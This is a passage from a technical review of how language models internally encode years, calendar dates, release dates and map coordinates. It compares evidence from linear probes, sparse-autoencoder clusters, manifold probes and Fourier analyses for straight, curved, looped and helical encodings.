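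### Arches and waves without a cycle

Statisticians found these curves long before they turned up in language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, 2008) measured the distance between each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often the two voted differently in 2005. They shrank large distances more than small ones, then drew a map from the result. It showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

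Diaconis and colleagues explained the shape with a model in which the members of a party stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Although the line is straight, the model's leading components are a sine and a cosine, which trace a horseshoe when plotted against each other. The open range of years poses the same mathematical problem. On the scale used for the years, their example has σ = 2, and the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives frequencies of k₁ = 1.84 and k₂ = 3.19. These match the 3.67 and 6.39 that Diaconis and colleagues found, which are about twice as large because their interval is half as long.

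Even a process with no structure can produce the same waves. In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction, independent of the steps before it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions traces Lissajous curves, which are plots of one sine wave against another, when it is plotted on its principal components. The first component is half a cycle of a wave. A linear probe that predicted the step number from this component alone would have an R² of 0.986, the same as for years on a half circle.

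Neuroscientists have had the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that principal component analysis produces "phantom oscillations", which are oscillating components that come from signals that are merely smooth or are shifted copies of one another. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components, so a wave in a plot is weak evidence of what produced it.

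When years form a curve, the bend is real, because principal component analysis only rotates the activations, and years on a straight line would vary along only one component. (In the House of Representatives map, by contrast, the transformation of the distances can itself create a bend.) A component that goes up and down over a century comes from smooth change over a range with two ends, so it does not show that the model represents anything that repeats.

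One way to test whether a wave is a true cycle is to change the range of years. In the example above, the third component has an apparent period of about 62 years when the data cover 1900 to 2000. If the data cover 1800 to 2000 and association falls off at the same rate, the apparent period becomes about 117 years. A true cycle would keep the same period, so one that follows the last digit of the year would still repeat every ten years. Karkada and colleagues remark that the shape of their curve hardly depends on the first and last year chosen, as we would expect if its waves stretch to fit the range.

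Many kinds of smooth similarity produce arches, so an arch in Gemma's activations is only weak evidence for the theory that word co-occurrence counts caused it. The prediction of wave sizes from the counts, the kinks at the world wars and the survival of the circle of months are better evidence, but all three come from word vectors.

Some similarities that fall with distance produce a straight line instead of an arch. If association falls with the square of the distance, as c − b(x − y)², then expanding the square gives 2bxy plus terms that depend on x alone or y alone. Subtracting the averages removes the other terms and leaves x as the single eigenvector, so the encoding is an evenly spaced straight line. A smooth, rounded peak is approximately quadratic near its top, so a range of years that is short compared with the width of the peak should give a nearly straight encoding. The same model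 could therefore have an almost one-dimensional encoding of 2010 to 2020 and a strongly curved one of 1700 to 2020.

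## Recovering the curve of years

A linear probe cannot reveal the shape of an encoding, because the researcher fixes its target in advance. Recovering the shape requires isolating the part of the activations that varies with the year, then measuring the order and spacing of the years along it and how much it bends. The most detailed attempt used written years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

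### Finding the years among 25,000 directions

Engels and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder with about 25,000 directions for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sorted the directions into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone, skipped tokens on which none of those directions was active, and computed principal components. They looked through about 500 clusters by eye, without searching for years in particular, and found one that held the years of the twentieth century.

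Clustering can find a curved feature because sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty for using many directions at once. Two directions are enough to span a circle, but most points on it would then need both. With more directions spread around the circle, the autoencoder can describe each point using only a few neighbouring ones. Neighbouring directions are similar, so they end up in the same cluster. When Engels and colleagues tried this on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, the clusters recovered both circles almost exactly.

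However, one cluster may hold only part of an encoding. For example, GPT-2 might also have a direction along which activations increase steadily with any number, including a year. If that direction belonged to a different cluster, the rebuilt activations would show the curved part of the encoding without the straight part.

### Why the same years look like a circle and an open curve

Engels and colleagues plotted the years on the second and third components and saw a ring. Modell and colleagues took the same cluster, kept only the tokens for those years, rescaled every activation to length one and plotted three components. They saw an open curve. The difference comes partly from the rescaling and partly from the extra dimension.

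Before rescaling, the first component mostly reflects the "intensity" described earlier, and the points form a cone. The second and third components show the cone viewed along its axis, with the occurrences of each year spread along a ray from the centre. Dividing by the length removes the intensity, so each ray shrinks to a small cluster and all three components can describe the year. The third component after rescaling should therefore correspond roughly to the fourth component before it.

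One turn of a coil spring looks like a closed circle from the end, but from the side its two ends are far apart. In the same way, 1900 and 1999 can be close together on two components and far apart on a third. Adding a component cannot bring two points closer together, so a gap visible in three components will remain when more are added. An open curve is therefore the better description. In Modell and colleagues' plots, the curves for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B also bend through a third component.

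### Order along the curve

To test the order of the years, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that left the whole set connected. They measured the shortest route through these links from the average activation for 1900 to every other point, and ranked the points by its length. Kendall's rank correlation between this ranking and the true years was 0.97, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order (ignoring ties). Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.99.

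This test is harder to pass by accident than a linear probe, which can impose an order through its weights. The researchers build the graph without the dates and use them only to choose the starting point and score the result. If the years lay on a closed circle, the distance from 1900 would rise until mid-century and then fall, giving a rank correlation of about zero. Decade groups in perpendicular directions would also fail the test, because all the other decades would be equally far from the 1900s.

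A straight line would pass, though. The test shows that the years form an open sequence that doesn't fold back on itself, but it doesn't measure bending. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) criticises work that calls nearest-neighbour statistics a manifold without recovering path lengths, curvature or topology. Modell and colleagues recover the order and the path lengths, while their evidence for the bend is the three-component plot. To put a number on it, a researcher could divide the direct distance between 1900 and 1999 by the distance along the curve. The ratio is 1 for a straight line and 0.64 for a half circle. (Figures here without a named source are direct calculations.)

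### Distance along the curve

Spacing is a separate question from order, and Modell and colleagues derive a way to test it on a bent curve. They assume that the cosine similarity between the unit vectors for two nearby years is a smooth, decreasing function g(d²), where d is the distance between the years on some scale. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d this is approximately

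2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Every short step along the curve therefore has length d√(−2g′(0)), and the factor √(−2g′(0)) is the same everywhere. Adding up these steps shows that the length of any stretch of the curve is proportional to the distance it covers on the chosen scale, however much the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues found that the lengths of the shortest routes through the graph were not proportional to the number of calendar years between two points, because recent years were further apart than early ones. So they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 came out in that year. Route lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this new scale. Cosine similarity also followed the new scale fairly closely, with a Chatterjee coefficient of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the distance determines the similarity exactly.

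On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the curve reaches its halfway point in 1970. A correlation of 0.99 does not establish the formula, however, because quite different spacings produce highly correlated distances. The next table shows how well distances under other spacings would match if the years lay exactly at log(2019 − year).

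| Spacing | Halfway point, 1900–1999 | Last one-year step ÷ first | Correlation with log(2019 − year) distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1949–50 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Square root of (2019 − year) | 1960 | 2.4 | 0.98 |
| log(2030 − year) | 1966–67 | 4.1 | 0.997 |
| log(2019 − year) | 1970 | 5.8 | 1 |

Even equally spaced years would give a correlation of 0.93, so the pattern in the scatter plot is more informative. The measurements are good evidence that GPT-2 small spaces recent years farther apart, but much weaker evidence that the spacing is logarithmic rather than following some similar function. They barely distinguish a scale anchored at 2019 from one anchored a decade later.

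The graph can also introduce errors. A single false link between two distant stretches of the curve can shorten many routes, and Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to prune such links by hand. Someone who knows the dates could easily prune towards the expected answer, so it would be better to settle on a pruning rule before looking at the dates. Modell and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested scales they had thought of in advance rather than learning the scale from the data.

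The smoothness assumption also affects the result. If similarity between activations had the sharply peaked exponential form that Karkada and colleagues found for word association, the distance between two years would grow with the square root of the interval, and a nine-year jump would be only three times as long as a one-year step. The shortest route would then use the longest available links, so its length would depend on how many neighbours the graph allows. The two accounts can both be correct if the cluster keeps only the slow waves, because the sharp peak comes from the fast ones. Modell and colleagues report that they usually needed a low-dimensional projection before distances matched a simple scale, and that the discarded components often had clear structure too.

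### Log-like spacing in other models

Later work using different measurements also finds that models distinguish years near the present more finely. *The Other Mind* (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. It compared the ratings with three distances: the difference in the logarithms of the years, the number of digits that differ, and a distance based on the logarithm of the time from 2025. The last predicted the ratings best in most models. When the prompt called the same digits "numbers" instead of "years", the logarithm of the number did best in most models, so the pattern around 2025 depends on the models treating the digits as dates.

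The paper sets the reference year to 2025 on the grounds that a fitted value would be hard to interpret. A separate check for the period in which models rated neighbouring years as least similar gave 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These results are consistent with a reference point in the recent past or present, but not with a single year for all five models.

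*The Other Mind* also found neurons that responded more strongly to years than to plain numbers. In the larger models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. For past years, the fit reached an R² of 0.756 in the layer of Qwen2.5-72B chosen for the best fit. Nonlinear neurons can produce this dip near the present even if the years lie on a straight line in the residual stream, so the dip does not show that they lie on a curve.

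*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between activations directly, but for durations from one second to one year. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 layers that counted towards the main test, in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is only indirect support for a logarithmic encoding of calendar years. A day is less than 0.3% of a year, so on a linear scale nearly all the shorter durations would fall on almost the same point, and logarithmic spacing should easily fit better. The years tested in GPT-2 cover a much narrower range, with the oldest only about six times as far from 2019 as the newest. Cacioli's statistics are more careful, because his permutation test allows for the dependence between pairs that share a value. The correlation of 0.99 for GPT-2 needs the same treatment, because one badly placed year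 affects every pair that includes it.

Cacioli argues that such findings are compatible with successful linear probes because a logarithmic scale is nearly straight over short ranges. This is consistent with the R² of 0.95 calculated earlier for twentieth-century years on a logarithmic line. A probe's score can also mean very little. Cacioli's probe had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, but it had 4,096 weights to fit only 26 numbers.

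Cacioli also offers a possible cause. A system with limited capacity works best when it gives common values more room, and if a value's frequency is inversely proportional to its size, the best spacing is logarithmic. In a sample of web text, the frequency of the integers from 1 to 1,000 fell off roughly as n to the power −0.77, which is close enough for the argument to apply. If mentions of a year fell off as 1/(2019 − year), the same argument would produce the spacing that Modell and colleagues fitted. Cacioli did not count mentions of years, so this explanation of their spacing remains a conjecture.

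None of these studies repeats the route-length test on calendar years in a newer model. A simpler version, measuring the distance between consecutive years, would be easy to run on the yearly averages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Other quantities also seem to have curved encodings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied several continuous quantities within fixed sentence templates and found curved shapes among their principal components.

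### The Manifold Probe

Graphs of nearest neighbours work less well for song titles. Two titles may have similar activations because the songs share a performer or genre, so a path through the graph may not follow the order of release dates. Modell designed the Manifold Probe for this situation. It assumes that each activation is the sum of a point φ(z) on a curve, where z is the release date, and a remainder that is independent of the date.

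The first stage searches, as described earlier, for the functions f(z) that a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts best. Each function is a sum of smooth basis curves with coefficients β, and its roughness penalty is the integral of its squared second derivative. The probe's weights are also penalised. Without that penalty, a regression with 4,096 weights and about 14,750 training titles would explain around 28% of the variance in its training data even if the target were pure noise.

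For any given f, the best weights are those of an ordinary ridge regression. Substituting them into the objective leaves a problem in β alone, whose solutions satisfy

[Hᵀ(I − A)H + λS]β = νΣβ

Here H holds the centred values of the basis curves at each title's date, and the matrix A turns any list of targets into its ridge predictions. The matrix S measures roughness, λ sets the size of the roughness penalty, and Σ is HᵀH divided by the number of titles n. Each solution β is a generalised eigenvector that gives one function, and functions with smaller eigenvalues ν are more predictable. Without the penalties, ν/n would be the share of the function's variance that the probe fails to predict. In practice, Modell finds the solution by alternating between a regression for the weights and one for the function, which lets him choose the penalties from the data as he goes.

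The second stage recovers the curve. For each function f_k, Modell regresses the activations on its values to find a vector u_k, the direction in which the activation moves as f_k increases. The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

An ordinary probe supplies only the weights, which need not point along u_k, and so cannot be used to draw the curve.

### Release dates in Llama-2-7b

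Modell applied the method to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half for training and half for testing. At every layer of Llama-2-7b, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself, and its test R² closely tracked that of an ordinary ridge probe.

This is the strongest evidence so far for describing release dates as linearly encoded, because the method could have fitted almost any other smooth function. A logarithmic scale would have been distinguishable from a linear one, since log(2023 − year), where 2023 is the year of Llama-2's release, shares only 88% of its variance with the year over this period. The roughness penalty does favour a linear function, whose second derivative is zero, but this bias is probably small because there are so many titles and the penalty was chosen from the data.

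The result would be consistent with the uneven spacing in GPT-2 small even if the model and material were the same. A curve can have the year itself as one coordinate while its other coordinates place consecutive years farther apart in recent decades. The Manifold Probe ranks functions by how well a weighted sum predicts them, which does not measure distance along the curve.

The R² values of the top five functions at layer 16 add up to 1.97. A one-dimensional encoding allows at most 1, so the further functions support an encoding with more than one dimension. If the function closest to the year has an R² of about 0.79, in line with Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the same model, the other four average about 0.3, so the year is much easier to read than the other functions typically are.

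The rotated functions roughly separate the decades, but this is poor evidence that Llama-2 itself has a feature for each decade. Modell used the Varimax rotation, which favours narrow bumps. Applied to any five slow waves over 70 years, it would tend to produce bumps about 12 to 14 years wide. Keeping ten functions would give narrower bumps, so the width depends on how many functions the researcher keeps.

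R² also doesn't measure how far the curve departs from a straight line, because a probe can read a small movement easily if little else varies in that direction. The lengths of the vectors u_k would show this. The functions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the squared length of u_k measures how much of the curve's variance f_k accounts for. If the vector for the year accounted for 99% of the total, the encoding would be almost straight, even if a probe could read other functions from it. In the half circle considered earlier, the vector for the year accounts for 83%.

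Some of the curve may also come from changes in the mix of titles. Fitting the probe to songs, films and books separately would remove part of that effect, but not the part due to changes of genre within each type. However, Modell shows that adding points from the estimated curve to activations shifts the release years the model gives, which suggests the model uses at least part of what the probe recovers.

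Separate fits would need more data than this dataset has. The share of noise that an unpenalised regression can fit is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of training titles. A model with activations four times as wide as those of Llama-2-7b would need about 59,000 training titles to keep that share at 28%. For small datasets, Modell suggests first reducing the activations to their leading principal components. This could discard a function of the date that the model stores along a low-variance direction, making the encoding look flatter than it is.

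## Testing dates for calendar cycles and digit patterns

The curve of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small is open: 1999 does not lead back to 1900. A full date such as "14 July 1989" also has parts that do come round again. The month and the day of the month repeat every year, and the weekday repeats every seven days. The digits of a written year repeat too, the last one every ten years, but only because people write numbers in base ten. A linear probe for the date can score highly whether or not a model encodes any of these cycles, so finding them takes other tests. (Figures below that name no source are direct calculations.)

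### A line joined to a loop

Let t be a date in years, so that 14 July 1989 is about 1989.53. A model that encoded only elapsed time, on a straight scale, would move the activation along one direction as t grows. A model that encoded only the time of year would place each date at (cos 2πt, sin 2πt), so every 14 July would share a point. A model that did both, in perpendicular directions, would place dates at

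(at, r cos 2πt, r sin 2πt)

where a is the distance the activation advances per year and r is the radius of the loop. These points form a helix, like a coil spring. Each day moves the activation a little way round the loop and a little way along the axis. After a year it is back on the same side of the loop, one turn further along. The helix has intrinsic dimension one and spans three dimensions, yet a linear probe recovers t exactly, because the first coordinate is proportional to t.

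The text of a date gives the year and the month as separate words, so a model could also add one contribution for "1989" and another for "14 July". That would produce a stack of separate rings instead of a helix. The stack would place 31 December 1988 a full year's step from 1 January 1989, as far away as 1 January 1988, whereas the two dates are neighbours on a helix.

When the dates cover many years, the loop barely affects the score of a probe for t. Over ten years of evenly spread dates, the time of year accounts for only 1% of the variance in t. A probe could reach an R² of 0.99 on a model that encoded only the year, and adding a perfect circle for the season would raise it only to 0.996. The headlines that Gurnee and Tegmark probed cover about this range, so their score for headlines is no evidence about whether Llama-2 encodes the season.

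The weekday would add another loop that repeats every seven days. This loop is more likely where the text names the weekday, since a date like "14 July 1989" doesn't include it.

### The loop of the 365 days

Modell and colleagues looked for the yearly cycle in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. They embedded the 365 strings from "1st January" to "31st December" and kept the first few principal components. On three components, the dates lay roughly around a loop. As they had done with years, they measured the distance between dates by the length of the route through a graph of nearest neighbours. These lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance, the number of days between two dates by the shorter way round the year.

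The correlation with calendar distance is more informative here than a similar correlation was for twentieth-century years, where it would be nearly the same for different spacings. If the dates lay evenly along an open curve from January to December, the correlation would be only 0.61, so the loop closes, at least on the components that Modell and colleagues kept. A component they discarded could still separate December from January.

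The correlation doesn't show that the model distinguishes days within a month. If all dates in a month shared one vector, and the twelve vectors were evenly spaced around a loop, distances around the loop would also have a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. This is a realistic alternative because the strings contain the names of the months. Comparing dates within one month, or on either side of a month's end, would help settle the question.

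The result also comes from an embedding of a complete text, not from the activations of a model that predicts the next token. In next-token models, the best-known loops are the circles of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, both loops also bend along a third principal component. A second harmonic would produce this bend while keeping the loops closed.

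### Scoring candidate shapes against each other

Judging shapes by eye becomes difficult when several look plausible. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, by Federico Tiblias and colleagues, replaces the plot with a competition between shapes that the researcher names in advance. Each shape comes with a formula for the ideal distance between two values. If δ is the gap between two dates as a share of the year, three of the formulas are:

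- line: δ
- half circle: 2 sin(πδ/2)
- circle: 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

The other candidates are a logarithmic line, a logarithmic half circle, a second version of the circle that uses distance around the loop, and a set of clusters at equal distances from one another.

For each candidate, the method computes a table of ideal distances between all the examples and finds positions that reproduce it, in up to three dimensions. It then fits a ridge regression from the activations to those positions. On examples held out of the fit, it compares the distances d̂ between predicted positions with the ideal distances d:

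S = Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd²

S is called the stress, and a perfect fit has a stress of zero. The paper reports −log S, so higher scores are better.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January". Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The dates had no year. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and the base versions of three of them. They computed scores for shuffled labels, shown in the last column of the table, for three of the models.

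| Quantity | Winning shape | Models (of 8) | Best scores | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date, no year | circle | 7 | 2.1–3.3 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Time of day | circle | 7 | 1.1–1.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Duration, 1 day to 4 years | logarithmic line | 8 | 2.7–3.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Named event, 1900–2000 | half circle | 6 | 1.1–2.6 | 0.5–0.7 |

The result for times of day is weak. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle scored only 0.07 higher than with shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle in that model at the last token of the time, but no organised shape at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the two times in each prompt may interfere with each other.

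The result for durations is clearer, since a logarithmic line outperformed an ordinary one by a wide margin in every model. But Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the durations they used were spaced roughly logarithmically, so the compression may be an artefact of the dataset.

Of these tests, the one on named events is the most similar to the test on song release dates, because a phrase such as "the day Pius X became Pope" contains no digits. The half circle fit best in all five instruction-tuned models. The paper gives scores for every shape in four of them, and in those the straight line had 17% to 25% more stress than the half circle. A rough calculation suggests that if the encoding were straight, with enough noise to score about the same, the line would still fit slightly better than the half circle, so the half circle's better fit is some evidence that the encoding of these dates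 bends. Another shape fit best in two models, the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B, but these answered only 1% of the questions about events correctly.

### What a winning circle establishes

The circle's advantage over other shapes was clearest for calendar dates, but the half circle fit nearly as well. In the seven models that Tiblias and colleagues compared by repeated resampling, the half circle's stress was 7% to 26% higher than the circle's. The two shapes differ most at New Year, since 31 December and 1 January are neighbours on the circle but as far apart as possible on the half circle.

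The scores can be this close because the method ends with a linear regression. Tiblias and colleagues note that it is the same as a linear probe, except that the targets are positions on a shape. It therefore tests whether those positions can be read out linearly, and a weighted sum of a closed loop's harmonics can approximate an open line or half circle. The regression could also recover a circle from one turn of a helix, even though 31 December and 1 January are far apart on the helix.

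In another experiment in the paper, Tiblias and colleagues fitted durations and starting dates together using straight-line distances, the only formula they had for two quantities at once. The day of the year then ran along a straight axis in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. So the same kind of date can form a circle in one fit and a line in another, depending on the target.

The winning scores also do not prove that the models arrange days in a smooth loop. A model that kept only the month, placing dates in twelve evenly spaced clusters on a circle, would have a stress of about 0.011 and a score of about 4.5 (assuming natural logarithms). That is higher than the best date score in any of the eight models, which was 3.27.

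The date task does not seem to require a circle, though Tiblias and colleagues argue that it does because dates loop. The question is who did something first, and an order from January to December is enough to answer it. The circle more likely comes from the names of the months, whatever the question. Tiblias and colleagues did find four clusters at the end of the prompt when they used the same kind of dates but asked who was born in summer. But they found them in a projection fitted to season labels, so the clusters do not rule out a circle of dates in other directions.

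### Cycles that come from digits

A written year is also a number, and language models encode numbers with cycles of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the encoding of a number n as a helix with a linear term and periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

h(n) ≈ c₀ + c₁n + Σ [a_T cos(2πn/T) + b_T sin(2πn/T)], summed over T = 2, 5, 10, 100

Here c₀, c₁, a_T and b_T are vectors. The sine for T = 2 is zero at every whole number, so the encoding spans up to eight dimensions. A linear probe could still recover n exactly from the linear term.

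If this formula applied to years, 1987 and 1997 would have the same position in the cycles of 2, 5 and 10, and only the linear term and the cycle of 100 would separate them. The cycle of 100 is hard to identify from a single century, because the years 1900 to 1999 go round it exactly once. The ring that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small could be this cycle, with a linear term elsewhere in the activation that keeps 1900 and 1999 apart. A longer range of years would test this conjecture. The years 1850 and 1950 would coincide on a ring with a true period of 100, whereas a smooth curve through both centuries would keep them apart.

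Researchers usually look for such cycles with a Fourier spectrum. They multiply each number's vector by a wave of a chosen period and add up the results. If the vectors rise and fall with the wave, the sum is large and the spectrum has a peak at that period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed spectra for embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in static word vectors such as GloVe. Even a list of how often each number appears in the training text had the same peaks.

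A peak at period ten can appear even when a linear probe cannot read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text, then fitted linear classifiers to predict the last digit of n. A transformer reached a Cohen's κ of 85%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect classification. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance even though its peak at period ten was larger than the transformer's.

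A peak at a period of ten doesn't guarantee that a classifier can identify the last digit, because the peak depends only on averages. The spectrum's total power at that period and its harmonics is proportional to the variance between the average vectors for the ten possible last digits. A classifier also needs the numbers with each last digit to stay close to their average, at least in some directions. In the LSTM, other variation in those directions swamped the differences between digits.

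A spectrum can have a peak at ten years even if a linear classifier can't reliably identify a year's last digit, as an example based on a construction in the paper's proof shows. Suppose all the years of a century lie on one straight line, a unit apart within each decade, with a wider gap between decades. The spectrum has a peak at ten years because the gap recurs every ten years. But years ending in 7 are scattered along the line among all the others, and by the bound in the proof, no linear classifier could identify the last digit of more than 19% of the years, compared with 10% for guessing. Because this encoding is one-dimensional, a ten-year peak is also not evidence that the years deviate from a straight line.

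Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out where the cycles come from. When they replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the classifiers fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between documents, keeping runs of numbers intact but removing them from their surrounding text, κ for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. If texts mention round years such as 1950 more often than neighbouring years, this could likewise produce a ten-year peak without any usable information about digits.

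These experiments concern whole numbers rather than years as such, and Fu and colleagues suggest weekdays and months as a natural next step. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B has similar activations for years with the same last digits. Digit cycles would produce this similarity, but it doesn't show that a linear probe could decode the last digit.

### Does the loop close?

The simplest check on a calendar loop is to measure the distance between 31 December and 1 January in the full activation space, since any projection, including a fitted circle, can hide a gap. If the loop is closed, this distance should be about the same as the distance across other month boundaries, such as 31 January to 1 February. Month boundaries are the right comparison because a change of month name may move the activation more than a change of day.

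If the dates include years, 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 make a poor pair because all four digits of the year change. A pair such as 31 December 1997 and 1 January 1998 changes only one digit of the year but still needs a control. The distance between 1 July 1997 and 1 July 1998 estimates the effect of changing the year alone.

For dates without a year, the next table compares the gap at New Year with linear probes for the sine and cosine of the calendar position, an angle that starts at zero on 1 January. The helix advances over the year by the diameter of its loop.

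| Encoding of the year's dates | R² for sine | R² for cosine | New Year gap ÷ largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, January to December | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1 |
| One turn of a helix | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Twelve month clusters on a circle | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Full circle | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

### Do sine and cosine predict new dates?

Probes for the sine and cosine of the time of year can score well even when the encoding is not a closed loop. A half circle does well on both, especially the cosine, although the two ends of the year are its farthest points. One turn of a helix scores perfectly, although its ends don't meet either. Good scores therefore show that the time of year can be read as an angle, but only the distance between the encodings of 31 December and 1 January shows whether the loop closes.

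If the test dates are random days, the training set will contain other days from the same months, and the probe can succeed by learning one angle per month name. Holding out whole months prevents this. If the months lie on a circle, the probe should then place a held-out month between its neighbours.

A researcher can test whether the encoding includes the day by converting the predicted sine and cosine back into a date and measuring the error. Random guesses are wrong by 91 days on average. If the model kept only the month, the average error could still be as low as about 7.6 days, so evidence for more than twelve positions requires an error clearly below that, or a correlation between predicted and actual dates within months. Even then, the effects of moving around the loop may not be continuous, since Gupta and colleagues found seven stable positions on the weekday circle.

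### Do wrong periods do worse?

A probe for a true cycle should outperform probes for meaningless periods, such as 300 days. This comparison requires dates from several years. Within one year, a smooth curve with enough components can reproduce a 300-day wave almost as well as a 365-day one. Over ten years, the 300-day wave does not stay aligned with the calendar, and a yearly loop would predict it with an R² below 0.01. Half a year and a third of a year are unsuitable for this comparison, because the harmonics of a yearly loop have exactly those periods. Using several ranges of years also guards against phantom oscillations.

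Fu and colleagues' results for numbers are an example of such a comparison and a reason for caution. The table gives κ for linear classifiers on the embeddings of single-token numbers below 1,000, for four of the eight pretrained models they tested.

| Model | Remainder after 10 | After 3 | After 7 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% |
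| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.9% | 73.7% | −10.1% | −1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 99.8% | −10.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, ten stands out clearly from the other periods. In DeepSeek-V3, a classifier can read all four periods, so passing the test at ten years would not by itself show that ten is special. A large model may hold enough information about each number that a linear classifier can read many of the number's arithmetical properties. Researchers making a claim about years should therefore report the margin over several wrong periods, using the same model and, where possible, the same number of classes.

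### Does the pattern survive a change of notation?

Writing a date in another format can help separate calendar cycles, which should persist, from digit patterns, which may not. In Llama-2, the last token of "1987" is the digit 7, so a ten-year pattern at that token could simply reflect the digit. The same problem affects a test by Fu and colleagues on numbers of up to six digits, which models split into several tokens. At the last token, classifiers recover the remainder after division by ten almost perfectly but cannot recover the remainder after division by seven at all. The last token always contains the last digit, which determines the remainder after division by ten, whereas the remainder after division by seven depends on the whole number.

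Tokenisation can also determine whether a model learns the cycles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on six-digit addition. The networks developed readable periods of 2, 5 and 10 when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The periods also depended on the numeral system, with training in base 15 producing periods of 3, 5 and 15 and training in base 16 producing none. Networks trained only on addition may learn numbers differently from language models, but the experiment shows that digit periods can depend on how numbers are written.

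Spelling a year out in words removes the digit tokens but keeps the base-ten pattern, since "nineteen eighty-seven" still ends in "seven". A notation that changes the final digit is a better test. In the Japanese era calendar, for example, 1987 is Shōwa 62. If the activations for Shōwa 62 line up with those for other years ending in 7 in the Western calendar, the model has converted the date. If they line up with those for numbers ending in 2, the cycle comes from the notation. Writing months as numbers, as in "31/12" and "01/01", is a similar test, because December and January are adjacent months but 12 and 1 are not consecutive numbers.

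Song titles avoid the problem, since most contain no digits from their release year. Each function that Modell recovered from Llama-2-7b covers roughly one decade and does not repeat in the next, so the functions are not a ten-year cycle. A researcher could look for such a cycle by fitting a probe for the last digit of the release year to the same activations, with periods of seven, nine and eleven years as controls.

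## Testing coordinates for a flat map, a bent sheet or a globe

Dates can only form a line or a curve, but places, which need two numbers each, can form a flat map, a sheet that bends through further dimensions or a closed globe. (Figures below that name no source are direct calculations and assume no noise.)

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, but whether the two are separable depends on the places as well as the model. If places covered the Earth evenly, their latitudes and longitudes would be independent, and a flat map of them would be separable. Real cities are confined to land, so their longitudes depend partly on their latitudes. At 30° south, for example, nearly all of them are in South America, southern Africa or Australia. Strictly speaking, even a perfectly flat map of real cities would probably fail the test. Evenly spread places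 on a globe also fail it, because the three coordinates of each point satisfy x² + y² + z² = 1, so no rotation can make them independent.

### What a flat-map probe scores on a globe

Suppose a model places each location at its position on a sphere of radius one. With latitude φ and longitude λ, the coordinates are

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

If the places cover the sphere evenly, the best linear probe for latitude uses only z, the sine of the latitude. Its R² is 0.99 because the sine is nearly proportional to the latitude except near the poles, where there is little area.

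Longitude is harder to read because it jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, while the globe continues smoothly. The best linear probe uses y alone, and its score is

R² = E[λy]² / (E[λ²] · E[y²]) = (π/4)² / (π²/3 · 1/3) = 9/16 ≈ 0.56

where E is the average over the sphere. No linear probe can do better on this encoding.

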